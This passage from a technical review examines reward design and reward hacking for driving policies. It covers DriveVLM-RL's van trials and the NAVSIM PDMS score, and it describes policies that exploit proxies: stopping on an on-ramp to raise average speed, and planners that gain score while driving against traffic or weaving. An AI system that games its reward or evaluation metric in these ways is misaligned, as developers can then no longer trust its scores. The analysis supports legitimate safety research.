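To test how well the rewards train a policy to avoid people, Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalty and let episodes continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcycle. During training, policies with the DriveVLM-RL reward averaged 476 such collisions, compared with 608 for VLM-RL. The difference is encouraging, but it is smaller than the DriveVLM-RL figure's standard deviation of 176 across three runs.

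In another run, Huang and colleagues removed the factors for speed, lane position and heading, and rewarded only the combined language score. Collisions fell from 0.20 to 0.10 per route, but the average collision speed rose from 1.8 to 9.5 km/h and the success rate fell to 40%. The car still averaged 14.0 km/h, close to the full system's 14.5 km/h, which doesn't fit well with their explanation that a policy can keep this score high by standing nearly still. Such behaviour would be a clear case of optimising a proxy at the expense of its goal.

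### Which view each reward uses

The formulas in *DriveVLM-RL* apply the static score to an overhead picture and the dynamic score to the front camera image. CARLA draws the overhead picture as a coloured map from its own records, so every nearby vehicle appears in exactly the right place, but a real van has no such map.

Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about which camera view the reward uses. When describing training, they write that the CLIP reward uses first-person camera images, but when introducing the two methods, they write that both static scores use overhead images. For the van, they assign the forward camera to the static score and a second, higher-mounted camera to the dynamic one, but their captions for the road results link the reward analysis to the "bird's-eye" view.

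If CLIP scored coloured maps during training and photographs on the van, the road test did not examine quite the same reward that shaped the policy. The change could make the score better or worse. CLIP was trained on ordinary captioned images, and a photograph of a real street may resemble those more closely than a simulator's map does.

### Moving the policies onto the van

A small neural network, the policy, drives the van. Huang and colleagues used CLIP and the larger model only to compute rewards during training. The larger model takes 0.58 seconds for a single pass, which is too slow for driving because the van needs a new command every 0.05 seconds.

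In CARLA, that network learned from an overhead grid with 14 layers, one for each category, such as road, vehicles or pedestrians. On the van, an "observation bridge" builds a similar grid from one front camera. A ready-made segmentation model labels each pixel, and a geometric formula places the labels on the grid as if the ground were flat.

Another component handles the controls. The policy outputs a desired speed and a desired curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the turning radius. The van converts the curvature into a steering angle δ using its wheelbase L:

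δ = arctan(L·κ)

For a turn with a radius of 20 metres, the simulated car needs a steering angle of about 8 degrees and the longer van needs about 10. A policy that output these angles directly would turn the van too little.

The policy was trained for about a million steps with CARLA's perfect grid, then for another half a million with grids that the bridge made from CARLA's rendered camera images. Fitting the system to the van took about 30 minutes and required no real driving data for training.

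The bridge places objects poorly. Huang and colleagues compared its grids with CARLA's perfect ones on 200 frames, using intersection over union (the area where two shapes overlap divided by the total area they cover). The road scored 0.35 out of 1, while vehicles, pedestrians, lane markings and traffic lights all scored below 0.01. The test is harsh for small objects because a pedestrian drawn half a metre to one side may not overlap the correct position at all. Even so, both policies had only rough information about where a pedestrian was.

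### Twenty trials per scenario

All the road trials took place on 23 December 2025. The van followed a car on one street. On another, it had to pass a parked vehicle with traffic cones and stop at a stop sign where a pedestrian might be near the crossing. Each policy had 20 trials per scenario. A safety layer limited the van to 15 km/h, and a safety driver could take over at any time.

| Scenario | Successes, DriveVLM-RL | Successes, VLM-RL |
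|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing an obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stop sign with pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 trials with DriveVLM-RL and 16 with VLM-RL. In the remaining DriveVLM-RL trial and two VLM-RL trials, the van presumably stayed safe but did not finish in time, the only other outcome Huang and colleagues define.

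The difference in car-following could be chance, as they acknowledge, but the other two differences are too large for that. The better policy was still far from safe. It required four interventions in 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%, and the van was moving no faster than a bicycle.

The reward is the most likely explanation for gaps this large, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gaps isolate the effect of the reward, because both policies used the same bridge and controls. However, they trained only one transferable policy with each reward, and chance affects how a training run turns out. Before transfer, DriveVLM-RL's success rate in CARLA averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across three runs. Repeating the trials on the van shows how one trained policy behaves, but not how much another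 policy trained on the same reward would differ, so establishing the reward as the cause would require several policies per reward.

It is also unclear how much of the stopping came from the policy. Before the trials, Huang and colleagues fed recorded footage from the van to the DriveVLM-RL policy and noted its target speed. In the stop-sign recording, the target was 32.4 km/h on ordinary frames and 30.0 km/h on frames where the detector had found a hazard. Both speeds are at least twice the limit, so that reduction alone would not have slowed the van.

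The paper notes that replaying single frames only approximates closed-loop driving. In the road run it describes in detail, the van slowed and stopped before the crossing. However, the pseudocode for the van includes an emergency brake that engages when an obstacle comes within a set distance. The paper doesn't report how often the brake engaged, and it may have caused some of the stops.

### Simulated results for the same policies

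In CARLA, replacing the simulator's perfect grid and direct controls with the bridge and the new controls roughly halved both success rates. DriveVLM-RL's fell from 57% of its test routes to 27%, and VLM-RL's from 40% to 20%.

Huang and colleagues write that the order in simulation foreshadowed the road results. The order was the same, but the difference in simulation was very small. In 30 simulated episodes after the transfer, DriveVLM-RL had 8 successes and VLM-RL had 6. DriveVLM-RL had 9 collisions to VLM-RL's 8, and ran 13 red lights to VLM-RL's 16. Nobody could have predicted from these figures that one policy would pass 15 stop-sign trials and the other 2. Average speed at impact favoured DriveVLM-RL more clearly, at 1.5 km/h compared with 5.8, but it varied widely between evaluation runs.

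Both policies did worse in CARLA than DriveVLM-RL did on the road because the simulated task was much harder. The simulated routes had dense mixed traffic and traffic lights, while each road trial contained one staged situation on a simple street. Comparing the simulator and road results statistically would require matching scenarios in both.

The policies also depended heavily on the town where they had trained. Huang and colleagues trained them in a single CARLA town and tested DriveVLM-RL in four others, where its success rate was between 0 and 10% both before and after the transfer. They conclude that their method can handle a new camera and a new vehicle but not new road layouts or traffic, and that the streets in Madison were simple enough to avoid the problem. The van's results therefore can't be extended to busier junctions, even nearby ones.

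A third policy, ChatScene-SAC, shows that a safety figure can improve while the driving gets worse. It uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving, and Huang and colleagues put it through the same transfer in CARLA. The table gives its end-of-training results before and after the transfer.

| Policy | Distance per episode | Episodes with a collision | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-SAC | 320 m → 72 m | 85% → 33% | 11.3 → 25.7 |
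| VLM-RL | 237 m → 101 m | 46% → 40% | 8.9 → 17.6 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 236 m → 86 m | 27% → 30% | 9.7 → 22.4 |

ChatScene-SAC collided more than twice as often per kilometre as before, although a much smaller share of its episodes included a collision. Its episodes had become much shorter, which gave it less opportunity to crash. Huang and colleagues recognise this and attribute most of the apparent safety gain to shorter, more cautious episodes.

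Collisions per kilometre also roughly doubled for the other two policies. Choosing policies by collisions per episode would favour those that stop early. Entrants on CARLA's old leaderboard gained points in a similar way, by abandoning their routes.

### Scoring live footage in shadow mode

During the trials, Huang and colleagues also ran the rewards in shadow mode, in which a model processes live sensor data but its output has no effect on the vehicle. This let them see how each reward scored real situations as they developed.

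While the van followed a car, both rewards stayed steady and positive. When the van approached the parked vehicle and cones, VLM-RL's reward stayed flat and DriveVLM-RL's fell. At the stop sign, with a pedestrian at the crossing, VLM-RL's reward again stayed flat, while DriveVLM-RL's turned negative. In these last two situations, the policy trained on VLM-RL's reward kept driving until the safety driver took over.

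Scoring the footage separately is the study's most direct test of the rewards. When a policy fails on the road, the cause could be the bridge, the controls, the training or the reward, and separate scoring rules out most of these. If a van is heading for a pedestrian and the score doesn't change, the reward has missed the danger, however well or badly the policy drives. The safety driver's decision to take over also gives a judgement of danger from outside the simulator.

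The method is safe and fairly inexpensive. A reward can run in shadow mode while a person drives, so developers could check it over thousands of hours of ordinary traffic before training any policy on it.

One would also expect the flat line from the formula, because VLM-RL's two sentences describe a clear road and a collision between two cars. A pedestrian at a crossing fits neither description, so there is little reason for the balance between the two similarities to shift. In CARLA, too, VLM-RL's policies hit more pedestrians and riders than DriveVLM-RL's did once the collision penalty was removed.

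The policy doesn't receive the reward on the road, so the falling reward can't have triggered the van's braking, although Huang and colleagues sometimes write that it did. At most, the policy learned from the reward to slow down in similar scenes in CARLA. The road traces don't establish that either, because the reward might respond differently to CARLA's images than to real ones.

The evidence is also limited. Huang and colleagues publish one representative episode per scenario, and they staged the hazards themselves. They don't state whether they computed both rewards on the same frames. If they computed each reward on its own policy's drive, the traces are harder to compare, although VLM-RL's flat line would then come from the drive that nearly ended in a collision. The uncertainty about camera views also applies here.

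According to *DriveVLM-RL*, neither a parked vehicle nor a cone should open the gate. Yet in the recorded footage of the obstacle scenario, the gate opened on 11 of 59 frames, and the larger model selected the sentence "An obstacle is on the road". The detector may have detected a person nearby or mistaken a cone for one. In that case, the reward fell at the right moment partly by luck, and it might not fall for the next parked car.

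Tests with a few staged hazards also can't measure false alarms. A reward that fell whenever a person was in view would pass the stop-sign test, but it would also fall whenever the van passed people waiting at a bus stop. The gate stayed shut for all 163 frames of the car-following footage, but that scene contained no pedestrians.

Huang and colleagues ran 120 trials. Scoring all of them with both rewards would show how often each reward fell before the safety driver intervened and how often it fell without cause. These counts would measure how well each reward tracks danger, which the paper now only illustrates with a few examples.

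### What the transfer theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee for the move from simulator to road. It sets a lower limit on the total reward the policy can expect to earn in the real vehicle:

real reward ≥ simulated reward − C₁·ε_seg − C₂·ε_pid − 2·R_max·δ / (1 − γ)²

Both rewards are discounted sums, with γ as the discount factor. The three subtracted terms represent different sources of error:

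- ε_seg is the average difference between the grids that the policy receives in simulation and on the road.
- ε_pid is the largest difference between the curvature the policy asks for and the curvature the van actually drives.
- δ is the statistical distance between the bridge's grids in CARLA and its grids on real streets. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common.

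R_max is the largest size a single reward can have. C₁ and C₂ depend on how sharply the reward and the policy respond to small changes, and C₂ also grows with the square of the maximum speed.

The last term makes the guarantee very weak in practice. Huang and colleagues use γ = 0.98, so the discounted total must lie between −50·R_max and +50·R_max. The last term equals 5,000·R_max·δ. If δ is 0.02, the term is 100·R_max, the entire distance between the best and worst possible totals. At that value or above, the theorem guarantees nothing about how well the van will perform.

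At a distance of 0.02, the best possible classifier, shown one grid at a time, could tell whether it came from CARLA or Madison only 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Huang and colleagues report no measurement of δ, but it is almost certainly much larger, because a simulated town and a winter street differ in their road shapes, parked cars and segmentation errors, all of which affect the grid.

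The proof also assumes that the reward changes gradually as the vehicle's state changes. A collision penalty violates this assumption at the moment of a crash, where a safety guarantee matters most. The vehicle's position is almost the same whether it hits a pedestrian or misses them by a centimetre, but the reward is very different.

Even if every error term were zero, the theorem would guarantee only that the van earns as much reward on the road as in CARLA, and that reward may not reflect the danger. If the reward stays flat as the van approaches a pedestrian, the van can keep earning it until impact. Better cameras and tighter steering control would shrink the error terms but wouldn't make the reward track danger. The theorem applies equally to both policies because they share the same bridge and controls, yet one needed four times as many interventions as the other at the stop sign.

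## Traffic experiments where the proxy and the true goal are both known

In the van trials, researchers could count how often the safety driver took over, but they had no exact measure of the danger in each trial. In a simulator, researchers can declare one formula to be the true goal, train a policy on a different formula, and calculate both. One such experiment involves cars merging onto a highway. Its true goal is short journeys and smooth traffic, not safety, but it shows how a policy can score better on a sensible proxy while scoring much worse on the true goal.

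### A car that stops on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which a car goes as fast as it can but slows down as it nears the car ahead. A trained policy controls the rest, setting each car's acceleration based on the position and speed of that car and its neighbours in front and behind.

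The true reward is higher when the average commute is shorter and the cars accelerate less. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars. The two seem interchangeable because faster cars arrive sooner in ordinary traffic.

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and never merge, which can produce a higher average speed. Suppose there are twenty cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows from 30 to 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If it stops and the others stay at 30, the average is 28.6, so the proxy is higher even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

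The true reward fell suddenly at a certain network size, without a gradual decline beforehand, so tests on smaller networks alone would have given little reason to expect the drop. Three of the four traffic proxies produced a sudden drop like this. The fourth, whose only flaw was giving too little weight to acceleration, was harmless. With the network size fixed, finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

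The networks were small even for 2022, so we can infer little about current policies from the size at which the drop occurred. But only the more capable networks learned the high-scoring mistake, even though it was available to all of them.

### Comparing a policy with a reference

The correlation between average speed and the true reward depends on the situations a policy gets into. It was negative in the runs that Pan and colleagues sampled from their own policies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a positive correlation in the same kind of merging simulation when the automated cars imitated human driving. Both results can be right, because average speed is a good sign of short commutes when cars merge but not when a car is blocking the ramp.

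Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this point. They start with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states the reference policy visits and the actions it takes in them. As before, reward hacking means that training on the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy.

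The first condition rules out rewards that never made sense, so training a car to maximise its commute time would be a mistake but not a case of a proxy breaking down. Under the second condition, a policy that does better than the human drivers is not reward hacking, even if it is far from ideal.

The definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's average squared error is at most 10% of the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.9. This bound holds only for situations the reference policy encounters, and the "true reward" is whatever the labels measure. Video2Reward, for example, learned from CARLA's infraction score, so a small error implies a high correlation with that score but not necessarily with real danger.

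### How much a proxy gain guarantees

With this definition, one can calculate how much of an improvement in the proxy must carry over to the true goal. Let P be the proxy and T the true reward. Standardise both by subtracting the reference policy's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 while the reference policy drives. If their correlation is r, then

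P = r·T + √(1−r²)·E

where E is the part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward. Under the reference policy, E also has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with T.

Now let a new policy drive, and write p, t and e for the new averages of P, T and E. All three averages were 0 before, so p is the gain in the proxy and t is the gain in the true reward, both measured in standard deviations. Averaging the equation gives

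p = r·t + √(1−r²)·e

A policy can therefore raise the proxy either by improving the true reward or, as the car on the ramp did, by finding situations where E is high.

How high e can go depends on how far the new policy's situations are from those of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measure this distance with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ² = Σ (new share − reference share)² / reference share

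The sum runs over all situations, and a situation's share is the fraction of time a policy spends in it, with later moments discounted. The average e is the sum of E × (new share − reference share), because the reference average is 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large a sum of products can be, then gives e ≤ √χ². Putting this limit into the equation and solving for t gives

t ≥ (p − √((1−r²)·χ²)) / r

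Laidlaw and colleagues prove this bound. They apply the same inequality to P − r·T, which equals √(1−r²)·E. The table shows the guaranteed change in the true reward when the proxy rises by one standard deviation.

| Correlation r | χ² = 1 | χ² = 4 | χ² = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.63 | +0.14 | −0.34 |
| 0.7 | +0.41 | −0.61 | −1.63 |
| 0.5 | +0.27 | −1.46 | −3.20 |

With r = 0.9, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.14 if χ² is 4, but it may have fallen by as much as 0.34 if χ² is 9. The lower bound on the change reaches zero at a χ² of about 5.3. A negative entry means only that the proxy result doesn't rule out a worse policy.

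Rare situations dominate χ² because it divides by the reference policy's share of each situation. If a policy raises the share of some situation from 1% to 20%, χ² is about 3.6. If it raises the share from 0.1% to 20%, χ² is about 40. If the reference policy never enters the situation, χ² is infinite and there is no guarantee. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a policy that does this is well outside the range where a high correlation offers any protection.

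### Penalising unfamiliar situations

The bound suggests training a policy to maximise the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty should be. In a complex simulator nobody can list every situation and how often it occurs, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations from the reference policy's. The more confidently this network attributes a situation to the new policy, the more reward the method subtracts. They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO).

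The table shows the median true reward in the merging simulation over five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy, imitating human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy with no penalty | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, χ² penalty on unfamiliar actions | −1.29 |
| Trained on the proxy, χ² penalty on unfamiliar situations (ORPO) | −1.15 |
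| Trained directly on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the result is about 25 times worse than human driving. With the ORPO penalty, the policy achieves 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, although the training itself did not use the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, which a developer on a real road couldn't do. A penalty that was too weak did much more harm than one that was too strong. At half the best strength, the median true reward was still −1.35, but the standard deviation across runs was about 30, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. At a quarter of the best strength, the median fell to −54. At two and a half times the best strength, it was −1.38.

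The penalty on actions did nearly as well in traffic, and it is easier to calculate. It compares what the two policies would do in the same state and ignores how often they reach that state. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that it can't provide a general guarantee, because small changes in action can add up. In their counterexample, a policy has a small chance at each step of moving from one state to another that it can never leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising that chance from 1% to 2% hardly changes the policy's actions, but it raises the share of discounted time spent in the second state from a half to two thirds.

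The two penalties are equivalent if a policy makes only one decision per episode, as a NAVSIM planner does, but not on a road, where it makes many decisions in a row. A policy that brakes slightly later than a human at each moment takes nearly the same actions, but may spend far more of its time too close to the car ahead.

Comparing actions was also a poor way to detect the blocked ramp. Pan and colleagues built three detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted one, and tested them on 23 policies, 7 of which they labelled problematic. Two of the detectors gave a problematic policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The third did so 71% of the time.

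### Training for the worst case

ORPO still optimizes one proxy and limits how far the policy can follow it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They train the policy to do as well as it can under whichever of these rewards gives it the lowest score.

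There is a formula for that worst case, and it follows from reversing the earlier equation. Write the true reward as T = r·P + √(1−r²)·F, where F is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. Since P and F are uncorrelated, the squares of their new averages can't add up to more than χ². If the proxy has already gained p, at most √(χ² − p²) is left for F to move in the wrong direction. The true gain is therefore at least

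t ≥ r·p − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − p²)

For a strong proxy, this bound is hardly different from the earlier one. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 4, it guarantees +0.145, compared with +0.142 before. The difference is larger for a weak proxy. With r = 0.5 and the same χ², the worst case improves from −1.46 to −1.00.

Liu and colleagues ran the merging simulation themselves, so their true rewards are on a different scale from those above. They calculated the worst case for r = 0.3 in standard deviations relative to the reference policy. They left out situations that the reference policy never enters.

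| Policy | True reward | Worst-case reward | Time in situations the reference never enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 | 0 |
| ORPO | −666 | −19,600 | 0.04% |
| Worst-case training | −750 | −268 | 0 |
| Worst-case training with known features | −675 | −11,900 | 0 |

Worst-case training improves the worst case by a factor of about 70 but reduces ORPO's gain in true reward by about a quarter. That might be worthwhile for a safety-critical system. However, a worst case of 268 standard deviations below human driving gives little assurance. The policy's true reward was well above the reference policy's, which shows how pessimistic the worst-case calculation is.

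The method's performance also depends heavily on the assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the policies trained with 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy. The other seven were reward hacking by the definition given earlier, even though their training was designed to prevent it. ORPO beat the reference policy at seven of the nine corresponding settings.

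One advantage of worst-case training is that r can be chosen without access to the true reward. Liu and colleagues picked r = 0.3 because it had the best worst-case score, and it was one of the two settings that worked. ORPO's developers had used the true reward for this step.

The last row of the table comes from a version that also assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with only the weights uncertain. This rules out most of the strange rewards behind the enormous negative numbers. When the features were those in the proxy (speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead), the worst case for this policy was +0.20, a guarantee of improvement. But the true reward uses commute time instead of speed, and when the feature list did too, the worst case fell to −0.12. So the guarantee holds only if the developers have listed the right features, and the proxy went wrong because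 one of its features was wrong.

### Why more training can lower the true reward

These results compare finished policies. Karwowski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why the true reward often rises and then falls during training.

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the discounted time it spends in each situation. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, because the time spent in a situation can't be negative and the total time is limited.

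If the proxy and the true reward point in directions less than 90° apart, moving the policy straight in the proxy's direction raises both. Eventually the policy reaches a face, where it has exhausted some way of improving. It then has to slide along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each new face, where the policy has to turn again. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely the true reward is to fall.

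Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. They used small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly chosen rewards. The pattern was common, occurring in 19.3% of their experiments, but the proxy was usually safe to optimise fully. The figure can't be applied to driving, where rewards are not random and the worlds are far larger.

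The geometry leads to a rule for stopping training early. If developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they can follow the proxy until they reach a face where some true reward within that angle would begin to fall. This happens when the proxy's rate of increase per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its rate when the policy could move freely. Training stops when the rate has halved if θ = 30°, but after a drop of only 13% if θ = 60°.

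The rule keeps the true reward from falling, but it can also give up a large improvement. Take, for example, a policy that chooses only two quantities, x and y, each between 0 and 1. The proxy is 2x + y, and both quantities start at zero. Training moves the policy straight to x = 1, y = 0.5, where x has reached its limit and only y can still grow. The proxy now rises at 45% of its original rate, so with θ = 30° the rule stops training.

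If the true reward is x + y, which is 18° from the proxy, stopping leaves it at 1.5 when it could have reached 2. If the true reward is x − 0.05y, which is just under 30° from the proxy, continuing would have lowered it from 0.975 to 0.95. The developers can't tell which is the case, so they lose a quarter of the achievable reward in the first case to avoid losing less than 3% in the second.

### Small errors everywhere or a large error somewhere

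The geometric account treats the proxy as an approximation and the angle as the size of its error. One can object that approximation error is not what makes Goodhart failures so damaging. If the proxy's total is within a small ε of the true total for every policy, the policy with the best proxy total loses at most 2ε of true reward compared with the best policy, because the proxy can overrate the first and underrate the second by at most ε each. Errors that are small everywhere therefore do little harm. In a catastrophic failure, the proxy is usually accurate in familiar situations but completely wrong in some others. This is a problem of generalisation and corresponds to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

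The ramp experiment fits this description. Average speed rewarded the car for blocking the ramp, so the problem was more than a slight inaccuracy in measuring traffic flow.

The angle between the two rewards can reflect an error of this kind because it takes all situations into account, including those that drivers rarely enter. But to calculate it, developers would have to know how the rewards compare in situations where they have no data. They can measure agreement only in ordinary traffic, where it may be excellent even when the angle is large.

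A reward fitted on simulated frames can fail through approximation error or because its definition omits a hazard. The CARLA-trained model that researchers tested on YouTube crashes also overrated the worst driving in its own simulator. That is an approximation error on familiar material, and more or better training clips could reduce it. More precise similarity scores would not have helped the language-image reward that stayed flat as a van approached a pedestrian, because neither of its sentences covered that hazard.

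The generalisation reading fits learned safety rewards better, because training keeps their errors small on the simulator's frames and events but does not limit them on a real street or in a manoeuvre that no clip contains. This also affects early stopping. Judged by the proxy, the true reward may look safe until the policy reaches a situation outside the data used to estimate the angle between the two rewards.

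In the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues, the correlation r reflects errors in familiar situations, and χ² accounts for the shift to unfamiliar ones. However, the bound assumes that both policies drive in the same world. If the reference data consist of CARLA frames, every real camera frame has a reference share of zero, so χ² is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, even before the policy has learned anything new.

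### What a developer would have to know

To use any of these penalties on a vehicle, a developer first needs a safe reference policy, with data recorded on real roads through similar sensors. The reference policy must be safe because the guarantee is only that the new policy will be no worse than it. If the reference policy often follows other vehicles too closely, the new policy may too.

Careful human driving is the obvious choice of reference policy. Tailgating and near misses are rare in it, so a policy that often produces them incurs a heavy penalty. But the penalty applies to everything rare, including good responses to emergencies. Few recordings show a driver swerving onto the hard shoulder to avoid a stopped lorry, so a policy trained this way may be less likely to do it.

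The developer also needs an estimate of r. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor ORPO has a principled way to choose it. They suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of situations, calculating the correlation and using the lower end of its confidence interval. With 100 labelled situations and a measured correlation of 0.9, the interval would be about 0.85 to 0.93.

An interval like this could be badly misleading for danger, because the standard calculation assumes roughly bell-shaped data and crashes are rare and extreme. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary driving, and one moment in 100,000 contains a crash that lowers it by 1,000. The proxy matches the true reward perfectly in ordinary driving but leaves out crashes. Crashes account for ten elevenths of the true reward's variance, so the real correlation is only 0.30. But a sample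 of 10,000 moments has a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case the measured correlation would be exactly 1.

With a correlation of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees an equal gain in true reward, however far the policy moves from the reference. With the real correlation and a χ² of 4, the true reward could have fallen by about 1.35 standard deviations despite the same proxy gain. A somewhat larger sample of ordinary driving would probably give the same false reassurance. The developer would instead have to collect dangerous moments deliberately, check how the reward scores them, and weight them by how often they occur on the road.

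## Training planners on the NAVSIM driving score

Researchers deliberately chose flawed proxies for the merging experiments, whereas NAVSIM's score, PDMS, is a proxy that developers of driving policies actually use. The policies in this section are planners, which output a path and leave steering and speed to a controller.

The *NAVSIM* score, PDMS, began as a benchmark but soon became a training target. The planner that won the first *NAVSIM* competition, in 2024, learned to predict the score's components for many candidate paths and used the predictions to choose one. Since 2025, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train planners on PDMS or other rule-based scores. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why leading driving models fail at simple turns, lists AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 among the planners whose reward is a rule-based score.

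When NAVSIM's developers tested established planners in 2024, the planners scored about 0.84, compared with 0.948 for the recorded human drivers. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a score of 0.946 for a planner called DrivoR. Taken at face value, that score means DrivoR drives about as well as a person.

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains reflect better driving. They compared how the same planners behave before and after optimisation for PDMS or something close to it.

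### From a plan to a score

A four-second plan consists of eight positions, half a second apart. NAVSIM joins them into a continuous path. Ten times a second, a controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow the path. The controller is a linear quadratic regulator, which balances distance from the path against the size of the commands, so it tends not to follow abrupt changes closely. A simple vehicle model then turns the commands into motion, treating the car as a bicycle with one front and one rear wheel that never slide.

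The controller turns the plan into 41 vehicle states, one every tenth of a second, as Li and colleagues describe. NAVSIM scores those states while the other road users follow their recorded movements. The score therefore depends directly on the states and only indirectly on the plan.

Zhu and colleagues write the whole process as

S(u) = G(h(m(T(u))))

Here u is the plan, T turns it into executed motion, m measures quantities such as acceleration, h converts each measurement into a subscore, and G combines the subscores. A real difference between two plans can disappear when T smooths it away, when h gives both plans the same subscore, or when the subscore does not affect G's output. Zhu and colleagues tested all three cases.

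### Driving on the wrong side

NAVSIM calculates whether a car is driving in the right direction, but its driving score, PDMS, gives the result no weight. To test the effect of this omission, Zhu and colleagues took paths that followed the route and shifted them sideways without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs in which one path went against traffic and both passed the collision and road checks and made nearly equal progress. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS was about 0.00002. If direction had been a multiplier in the formula, as collisions are, the difference would have been about 0.80.

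The collision term does not fill this gap. It detects an oncoming car only if one happened to be there in the recording.

Some planners' direction scores fell as their overall scores rose. Reinforcement learning raised the PDMS of ReCogDrive-2B, a planner with two billion parameters, from 0.863 to 0.905, while its direction score fell from 0.980 to 0.967. This decline is small and not inevitable, since another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures.

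A method called TOAD shows the same drift without training. It keeps a planner's weights fixed and searches for a higher-scoring path each time it plans. On difficult scenes, one round of search raised the PDMS of the candidate with the best predicted score by 0.008 and lowered its direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's penalties against uncomfortable or unusual paths kept the path it chose closer to the correct side of the road. When TOAD searched with a newer score that includes direction, its direction score rose slightly, but that version also used a different trained model.

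### Differences below the threshold

PDMS scores comfort only by checking that the motion stays within fixed limits, and almost every plan passes. Across the planners and scenes that Zhu and colleagues evaluated, plans failed the comfort check in 410 of 291,504 cases, or 0.14%. On difficult scenes, human drivers and two versions of a planner called DiffusionDrive typically used only about a third of the permitted range. A planner could therefore drive much more roughly without lowering its comfort score.

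Thresholds also produce ties. DiffusionDrive's second version evaluates 800 candidate paths per scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of about 147 per tie. The tied paths ranged from nearly steady to strongly weaving, and PDMS did not favor the steady ones.

Plan-R1 is a planner trained on a related score. In closed-loop simulation, its overall score rose after reinforcement learning, but its average peak jerk along the direction of travel also increased, by 18% in replayed traffic and 24% in traffic that reacted to the planner. Its comfort score fell by less than 0.01 in both settings.

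The time-to-collision term, which matters more for safety than the comfort term, also has a single threshold. A plan that comes no closer than 1.2 seconds to a collision gets the same score on this term as one that stays at least three seconds away.

Scoring comfort on a finer scale would help less than expected. Zhu and colleagues replaced the comfort test with three continuous measures, and DiffusionDrive's second version still beat the first, although its plans are far more erratic. All three measures assessed comfort after the controller had smoothed the plan.

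### What the controller smooths away

This smoothing has a large effect. After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive-2B's average peak planned acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the peak in the executed motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Qwen-Drive, a planner built on a model that reads both images and text, planned peaks of 1.65 m/s² after the same kind of training. The controller reduced them to 0.28, which is gentler than the 0.32 it produced from human paths.

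To test how sensitive PDMS is to weaving and abrupt speed changes, Zhu and colleagues edited the plans and scored them again. Smoothing the positions in DiffusionDrive's plans removed at least 70% of the weaving but changed average PDMS by less than 0.01. For Qwen-Drive, they evened out the speed along each path, which nearly halved the sharpest speed change but changed PDMS by only 0.0002.

A real car also has a controller, and if it turns a jerky plan into a smooth drive, passengers and pedestrians experience only the smooth drive. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has not failed if a controller makes the whole system work well. The problem arises if the planner's gains depend on that particular controller.

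### Gains that reverse

Zhu and colleagues ran the planners in closed loop in World Engine, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes and renders new camera images as the car moves. Each run lasted four seconds, and the planner made a new plan every half second. They used 288 scenes and executed the plans in two ways. With tracking, NAVSIM's controller and bicycle model drove the car. With playback, the simulator moved the car directly to the position planned for half a second later, at the speed the plan implied. Everything else stayed the same, including the first plan in every scene.

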